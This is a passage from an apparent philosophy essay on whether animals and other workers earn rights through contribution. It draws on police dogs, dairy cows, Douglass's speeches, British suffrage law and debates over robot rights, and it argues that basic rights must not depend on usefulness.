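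Animals have these rights as workers, not as repayment for what they have contributed. A puppy on its first day of police training has a right to safe equipment, even though it hasn't found anything yet and may never pass the course. If it fails, the police still have to find it a home, because they bred or bought an animal that depends on them. The rights to safety and rest protect the dog from being harmed by its job, and they would be just as strong if the job turned out to be worthless.

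Abolitionists may object that labour rights will make an unjust practice look respectable. They have a point when an animal cannot refuse, since a rest break does not make forced work fair. But dogs will continue to search for explosives regardless of this debate, and rules will make them safer. The rules should include Blattner's right to refuse, so that a dog that repeatedly hangs back from the van can leave the job.

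### What work can earn

Retirement is the most promising candidate for a right that animals earn. Florida's fund for former police dogs looks like a reward for years of work, but its shorter service requirement for dogs injured on duty looks more like compensation. A reward is based on the benefit a dog produced, and compensation on the risks and harm it bore. A dog that searched luggage for years without finding a bomb may have produced less benefit than one that found a bomb, but it took the same risks and its hips are just as worn.

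Compensation is the better ground for many working animals' claims. The animals did not agree to take risks for people's sake, so those who exposed them to harm should repair it as far as they can. Reciprocity can add a claim when the work has gone well, because the people a dog protected have benefited from its efforts.

On Kymlicka and Donaldson's theory, however, every domesticated animal already has a right to health care. If Florida gave all its dogs the treatment they needed, a special fund for police dogs would seem unnecessary. Work would still affect who owes the care. If police training wore out a dog's hips, the police force should pay for the treatment, whereas the public or a family would pay for a pet's. Similarly, Green Mountain College owed Lou treatment for his leg that it did not owe to an ox on a neighbouring farm.

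Work can also earn an animal more than the minimum that all members should have, such as retirement with the handler it knows. Whatever it earns must be good for the animal. A dog can't want a military rank or medal, and would presumably prefer a warm place to sleep. Wages would help only if somebody spent them on the dog.

Animals cannot earn basic rights by working, because they already have them. Until 2000, the American armed forces commonly put down military dogs that could no longer serve. Robby's Law, a federal law passed that year, let former handlers, police forces and other suitable people adopt them. If dogs have a right to life, killing healthy dogs wronged them, and killing a healthy dog that had failed its training would have been just as wrong, even though supporters of the law could see adoption as a reward for loyal service.

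An animal also does not have to earn a home, food and ordinary medical care from the people who made it dependent on them. They owe these even to the bad-tempered dog under the bed. Service should not outweigh urgent need either. If a vet can see only one patient, a retired police dog with a sore hip has no right to go ahead of a pet that is bleeding to death.

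## The objection that contribution-based rights serve those who grant them

What a retired police dog can claim for its service depends on how much people think the service was worth, and the people who decide are the ones the dog served. Critics of contribution-based rights find this suspicious. Their complaint goes further than the charge of anthropocentrism, because a right can depend on humans without benefiting them, as when a nation protects whales at great cost to its fishing fleet. The new complaint is that contribution-based rights are a good deal for whoever hands them out:

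1. Those who benefit from a being's work decide what counts as a contribution.
2. They count what suits them.
3. They can withdraw the being's rights when it stops being useful.
4. So these rights serve those who grant them, and don't reliably protect those who hold them.

All three premises are often true. What they prove depends on whether "serve" refers to people's reasons for granting a right or to what makes the right binding.

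### Motive and justification

A landlord mends a tenant's boiler because he is afraid she will sue. His motive is selfish, but her right to heating comes from her lease, and she would have it even if he were sure she would never complain. Suppose another landlord has a self-interested justification as well as a self-interested motive. He says he ought to mend the boiler only because a warm flat will sell for more. By his reasoning, his tenant has no complaint if he decides not to sell.

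We can test whether a duty depends on the grantor's benefit by imagining that the benefit disappears and asking whether the duty does too. Under mutual advantage it does, since we would owe nothing to those who can neither help nor hurt us. The duty also disappears in Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AI systems contract rights, which appeals to human safety. Under reciprocity the duty remains, because people still owe a retired miner his pension when he can no longer strike.

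The three premises describe what powerful people do, so they establish at most a self-interested motive for granting rights. A legislature may fund dogs' vet bills to please grateful voters, but the dogs may still have a claim to the treatment.

But motives also matter because they affect whether others can trust a decision. A judge should not try a case against a company in which she owns shares, because even if her verdict were correct, the other side would have no reason to trust it. Gunkel complained that humans are both judge and jury about who counts as a person. When they decide what rights they owe for work they have already received, they also have an interest in owing less, which is a good reason to look closely at how they decide.

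### Who sets the measure

A fruit farmer pays his pickers by the basket and supplies the baskets, which get slightly bigger every year. The pickers earn a real right to their pay, and there is nothing wrong with paying by the amount picked, but the farmer controls the unit that measures their work. The pickers can weigh the apples, ask what the next farm pays, or quit, while an ox can't do any of these things.

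Dairy cows are the best evidence that people recognise animals' contributions only when it suits them. A cow produces several thousand litres of milk a year, worth more than many police dogs will ever save anyone. She could live for fifteen years or more, but most dairy farms send her to slaughter by about age six. If contribution always earned retirement, she would have one of the strongest claims of any animal. Hardly anyone proposes a retirement fund for dairy cows, probably because there are millions of them and retiring them would make milk very expensive.

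Even if the cow makes no effort and the dog works, she too bears burdens for people's sake. The risks and strains of repeated pregnancy are the kind of burden that gives a working dog a claim to compensation. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel suspects that many of our prejudices about animals follow the purposes we use them for, such as food or companionship, rather than their species. He also points out in *More Equal Than Others* that octopuses are good candidates for legal rights partly because few humans have a vested interest in them. He means this as practical advice to reformers, and it is probably sound, but it also implies that rights will be hardest to secure for animals where people profit most from them.

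Still, people sometimes accept restrictions that disadvantage them. *In defence of sentient rights* (Cochrane, 2026) gives the examples of Britain's 1835 ban on bear-baiting and the American Endangered Species Act of 1973. Neither law rewarded the animals for any service. The second premise therefore describes a strong tendency that has exceptions. It shows that the beneficiaries shouldn't be the only ones to choose the measure of contribution, but not that a fair measure is impossible.

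### When usefulness ends

A typist loses her job when her firm buys software that does it better. Her wages stop, which need not be unjust, because she no longer does the work. But the firm can't ask for last year's wages back, or cut her pension on the ground that the software would have done thirty years of typing for a tenth of the price.

So the third premise is true of only some contribution-based rights. A right that depends on future usefulness ends when the usefulness does, while a right based on past work survives injury and replacement. Green Mountain College considered only future usefulness when it argued that Bill and Lou would keep eating without replacing a tractor.

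People who hold power can ignore a debt for past work, but then they violate the right. Withdrawing a right and violating it may feel the same to an ox on its way to the slaughterhouse, but only when the right is violated can the ox's defenders say that the owner has broken the rule he claimed to follow.

### Whether rights rise with output

If a fair return is proportional to what someone contributed, people who contribute more have a right to more. This is acceptable for bonuses but not for basic rights, which aren't proportional to achievement.

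A society can avoid comparing outputs by using a threshold, as Florida does with years of service. Every dog that meets the threshold is entitled to the same benefits, so those above it are not ranked. But those below it are worse off, because they get nothing. The grantor also chooses where to set the threshold.

### Soldiers, war workers and the vote

Excluded groups have often cited their service to a country when claiming rights in it. In July 1863, during the American Civil War, the Black abolitionist Frederick Douglass urged Black men in Philadelphia to enlist in the Union army. In the version of his speech printed in The Civil War Monitor's *Voice from the Past*, he said that once a Black man had a uniform and a musket, no power on earth could deny that he had "earned the right to citizenship".

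Eighteen months later, Douglass had changed his emphasis. In *What the Black Man Wants*, his January 1865 speech in Boston, he said that Black men wanted the vote "because it is our right, first of all". He demanded it immediately and unconditionally for Black men in every state, whether or not they had fought.

He still argued from their service. A man who knew enough to fight for the flag, he said, knew enough to vote. This treats service as evidence of a capacity the man already had. He also appealed to the nation's honour, arguing that the government had asked Black southerners to incur their masters' deadly hatred and that it would be shameful to abandon them afterwards. Finally, he told his audience that the Union would need loyal voters in the South to offset the defeated Confederates. Only this last argument appeals to the interests of those who would grant the vote, and it is the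 only one that would have no longer applied if the Confederates had all become loyal citizens.

Douglass said the United States had treated Black men as citizens three times, in 1776, in 1812 and when it needed conscripts for the Civil War. "Shall we be citizens in war, and aliens in peace?" he asked. Without the vote, he said, a freed man "holds his liberty as a privilege, not as a right". Douglass had lived under contribution-based rights, and he was objecting that they served those who granted them. Yet he was also accusing the country of taking Black men's service and giving them too little in return, which makes sense only if the country owed them something for it.

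The former British prime minister H. H. Asquith had opposed votes for women throughout his career, but in March 1917 he told the House of Commons that he had changed his mind. He asked of the country's women, "How could we have carried on the War without them?", which sounds like offering the vote as a reward. But according to Hansard (1917), the official record of debates, he said he was moved still more by the fact that Parliament would have to settle questions about women's work after the war. He thought it neither just nor expedient to do so without giving women a direct say. That argument rests on how the decisions would affect women, so it would also apply to a woman who had spent the war in bed with tuberculosis. Lord Henry Cavendish-Bentinck, another supporter of reform, thought women had the same right as men to help shape society, and refused to base their claim on their war work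 at all.

The law that followed fits poorly with the idea of a reward. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act* (1918) let a woman vote in an ordinary constituency only if she was thirty or over and she or her husband met a property test. Most men could vote at twenty-one, or at nineteen if they had served in the war, but service did not lower the voting age for women. So a nurse of twenty-five who had worked for the Red Cross in France could not vote, while a householder's wife of fifty who had done no war work could.

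Asquith said that the age limit was partly meant to stop women from outnumbering men among voters. A campaigner had told him that younger women needed the vote most, and that any age limit should be an upper one. Men praised women's contribution, but they did not give the vote to so many women that men might lose their majority.

The same Act took the vote away from conscientious objectors for the rest of the war and five years afterwards, unless a tribunal certified that they had done war service or other work of national importance. When the Commons debated the idea in November 1917, Lord Hugh Cecil objected that Parliament had offered these men an exemption from fighting and now meant to punish them for accepting it. He also asked why, if military service was such an important qualification, the bill gave votes to young men in Ireland, where there was no conscription. The minister Andrew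 Bonar Law had defended the proposal as a deterrent to conscientious objection, according to Hansard. A deterrent is meant to influence future conduct, so the proposal was hardly an attempt to assess what each man had contributed.

Some objectors refused every alternative the state offered, and a defender of reciprocity might compare the objectors with someone who could help with the harvest but prefers to live off the others. But a man who won't kill may be willing to teach or farm, and the tribunal decided whether that counted. The vote is also one of the main ways citizens can dispute what counts as national importance. If citizens lose it for failing the official test, the people most likely to object to the test can no longer vote against those who set it.

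Parliament did not repeat the disqualification. In Hansard (1945), the home secretary, Herbert Morrison, told the Commons that the new electoral law contained no such rule. Another member asked whether it wasn't true that many of the men disqualified after the earlier war had later sat in the House, some of them in the cabinet.

### Usefulness in Nazi Germany and pandemic France

Nazi Germany made survival depend partly on usefulness. From 1939, asylums and homes had to report their patients' diagnoses and how much work they could do, and doctors used these reports to choose whom to kill. By August 1941 the programme, now known as Aktion T4, had gassed about 70,000 people, and staff in many institutions went on killing patients with drugs and starvation after that. Propagandists called disabled people "useless eaters" and told taxpayers what they cost. Patients who did useful work for their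 institution were more likely to survive. The programme served Nazi doctrines about heredity as well as the aim of saving money.

Supporting pensions for police dogs doesn't commit anyone to anything of this kind, since a pension is an extra benefit and these victims lost their lives. But the case shows how dangerous it is to make contribution necessary for basic rights. It would also be a mistake to answer the Nazis by pointing out how much their victims contributed. Many did contribute, through their work or their affection, but killing them would have been just as wrong if the forms had been accurate.

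France used contribution very differently during the Covid-19 pandemic. In September 2020, the government told local officials to speed up citizenship applications from foreign residents who had worked on the front line, including nurses, carers, cleaners and cashiers. These applicants could qualify after two years' residence instead of the usual five. Within a year, more than 12,000 people had gained citizenship this way.

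The state chose the measure, and who met it was partly a matter of luck. A cashier in a supermarket could qualify, but a cashier in a clothes shop that the government had closed could not. France also gained by keeping workers it needed. But the third premise fails here, because the new citizens kept their citizenship after the pandemic ended. The scheme gave them a secure status that they could use against the state, including a vote, which is what Douglass had asked for. The scheme also took nothing from the cashier in the clothes shop, who could still apply under the ordinary rules. Her complaint is that she has to wait longer, and it would be far more serious if the scheme had decided who could see a doctor.

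### Equality among humans

So far the worry has been that powerful humans will measure others' contributions unfairly. A fair measure might also harm humans if other beings contributed more.

In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel (2025) thinks people are right to fear that rights for AI would erode the rights and status of human beings, mainly because most proposals base a robot's entitlements on its individual characteristics. If a robot gets rights because it reasons well, somebody will question the rights of humans who reason less well. Fasel calls the general idea "Meritocracy". In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2025) describes it as the view that beings with more capacities and better-developed interests must have more and stronger rights, and says that it puts vulnerable humans at risk.

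Fasel writes about capacities, but output would be a worse basis for rights. A person's capacity to reason stays much the same from week to week, while output depends on health, tools and what customers want. If rights rose with output, a machine that did the work of a thousand clerks would have stronger rights than any of the clerks. A theory that critics accuse of favouring humans would then rank most humans below such machines. It would clearly serve only the machine's owners, at least while they could collect what it earned.

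Fasel's remedy is to give rights to groups, so that every member of a species would have the same legal rights, whatever its abilities. Robots have no species, so he proposes "quasi-species". Fasel's *Robot rights without human frights* (2023), a talk on the same theme, defines a quasi-species as a group that cannot be divided further, whose members have no biological species but resemble one another more than they resemble members of other groups.

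Cochrane thinks this is the wrong kind of group. He argues that species membership in itself has no more moral importance than having green eyes. He would admit every sentient being to the "rights club" as an equal member, so that a cleverer or more sensitive being has no higher rank. Fasel doubts that this will reassure people who worry about human equality, because sentience may come in degrees and some people have permanently lost it. Cochrane accepts that these people would not have fundamental rights of their own. But he points out that they are very few, that brain scans have found awareness in some patients doctors had thought were in a permanent vegetative state, and that the interests of families still limit what anyone may do to them.

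Neither proposal lets a being's basic rights grow with its achievements. A defender of the contribution view could copy this by granting equal basic rights to everyone who contributes anything at all. But the woman in the care home who has been profoundly disabled since birth might still not qualify, and neither Fasel nor Cochrane would exclude her.

The political theorist Anne Phillips avoids measurement altogether. In her book *Unconditional Equals*, which Philosophie.ch (2023) reviews, equality is "a commitment and a claim", and people bring it about when they refuse to accept an inferior status. This fits Douglass's second speech better than his first, because in the second he didn't ask white Americans to assess Black men's record. In a reply to Fasel (IACL-AIDC Blog, *Escaping Species Hierarchy*), she says that humans are of equal status simply because they belong to the same species,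 "nothing more, nothing less". Her account protects people who can't make a claim for themselves only if the rest of us keep our commitment to them. It isn't meant to cover animals, because she doesn't think equality is the right principle for nonhuman life.

Relationalists might hope to protect human equality by no longer basing moral status on a being's properties. Some philosophers propose that human moral status, too, comes from the interactions and practices through which people learn to respect and value one another. The doubts that *Dangerous liaisons* raises about social AI also apply to this proposal, since people are often mistaken in how they relate to others morally, and machines that imitate humans make such mistakes more likely.

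A man might thank his companion app every evening but never learn the name of the woman who washes his mother. If relationships determine moral status, the app has gained some and the carer has lost some. Most people would say instead that he is treating the carer badly, and that his attachment to the app doesn't change what he owes her. We need a reason from outside his relationships to justify that judgment. *Dangerous liaisons* argues that the properties view, which bases moral status on traits, also has a problem, because machines display those traits. But a machine that only displays a trait doesn't have it, so someone who holds the properties view can at least explain what the man has got wrong.

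The carer's contribution could also be a reason, since she has washed his mother every day for years and he owes her thanks and decent pay. But she was entitled to courtesy on her first morning, before she had done any work.

### Manufacturing attachment and dependence

A company that sells companion robots has a reason to make its customers fond of them. Suppose the law gave a robot the right not to be switched off once its owner had become attached to it. Cancelling the subscription would then violate the robot's right. The company would profit from features that deepened the attachment, such as a voice that trembles when someone reaches for the switch, and lonely customers would be the easiest to trap.

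Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that AI systems should evoke reactions that match their real moral status, which would forbid a trembling voice in a system that feels nothing. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* they add that designers should avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear. Companies would have to give up sales to follow either principle, so relying on their goodwill would be unwise. Pasandi and Pasandi compared seven governance frameworks for AI and found that the frameworks treat every encounter with AI as the use of a tool. Pasandi and Pasandi propose "relational impact assessments" and work through a sample for a companion system already in use. A regulator could require such an assessment without first deciding whether the system has any rights.

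Rights for robots could serve the robots' makers more directly. Birhane and colleagues (2024) warn in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that claims for robot rights could shield today's AI and robotics from legal accountability. If a delivery robot could hold property and owe damages in its own name, a pedestrian it ran over might have to sue a robot with no money, while the firm that sent it out kept the profits.

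Breeders can create both attachment and dependence. They have given some dogs flat faces and large eyes, which many buyers find very appealing. Many of these dogs struggle to breathe, so they need more care from whoever takes them in. On a relational view, the buyer's affection and the dog's dependence both strengthen the dog's claims, but the breeder who created both has already been paid.

A better answer to this is to make breeders pay for the dog's care. Denying the dog that care would be cruel, since it had no say in how it was bred. A breeder who had to pay for every dog's breathing treatment would soon start to breed dogs with longer noses. Breeders, like parents, have duties to those they bring into the world, and Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that the makers of AI systems with moral status would probably have them too.

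Contribution is harder to fake than charm, because an outsider can check whether a dog found the explosives. But a maker can still influence what a worker wants in return. Suppose an engineer could build a sentient worker that wanted nothing except to go on working. It would produce a great deal and ask for nothing, and the engineer might say that he could give it nothing and still treat it fairly. If a fair return is whatever satisfies the worker, he is right. This is a reason to measure the return partly by what the worker has given, and to ask whether anyone may create a being whose wishes are so convenient for its maker.

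### A debt that costs the debtor

The best reply to the charge that contribution-based rights serve those who grant them is that a claim to fair return takes something from the person who owes it. Imagine a cart horse that works for twelve years and earns its owner £3,000 a year more than it costs to keep, or £36,000 in total. It could then live for another eight years, which would cost the owner £2,000 a year. An owner who cares only about money will have it slaughtered on its last working day and keep the full £36,000. If he owes it a retirement, he has to spend £16,000 keeping a horse that no longer works for him.

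The owner still comes out £20,000 ahead, which a critic may take as proof that the arrangement serves him. But fair exchanges usually leave both sides better off, and nobody thinks a wage is a fraud because the employer also profits. The test is whether the rule ever requires the owner to act against his interests, and here it does so for eight years. Self-interest could not justify that requirement, because it applies only once he has stopped benefiting.

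This reply works only if the horse's basic rights don't depend on its work. If the horse has no right to life, its owner can avoid paying the whole £16,000 by killing it on its last afternoon of work, or by selling it to someone who will. For the same reason, human workers have seldom had to rely on gratitude alone. A miner's pension is safer when the law also forbids the mine's owner to harm him and lets him vote for the people who make the pension rules.

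Even with basic rights in place, the reply doesn't cover every case. A second horse breaks its leg in its first month, when it has earned the owner £250. A return for that contribution would pay for about six weeks of care. Its claim to longer care must come from its injury in his service and its dependence on him, and neither is weaker because the horse earned little.

The owner may also still decide what counts as a fair return. He could announce that twelve years of pulling carts is worth one year in a field, and the horse could not dispute it. Someone independent of the owner has to speak for the horse. Unions and courts do some of this for human workers, but most working animals have nobody comparable.

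The reply also assumes that people will recognise the debt. They do so most readily for a few hundred police dogs, at little cost to taxpayers. Dairy cows have given more and would cost far more to repay, and they are unlikely to be retired to pasture as long as the people who drink their milk decide what counts as service.
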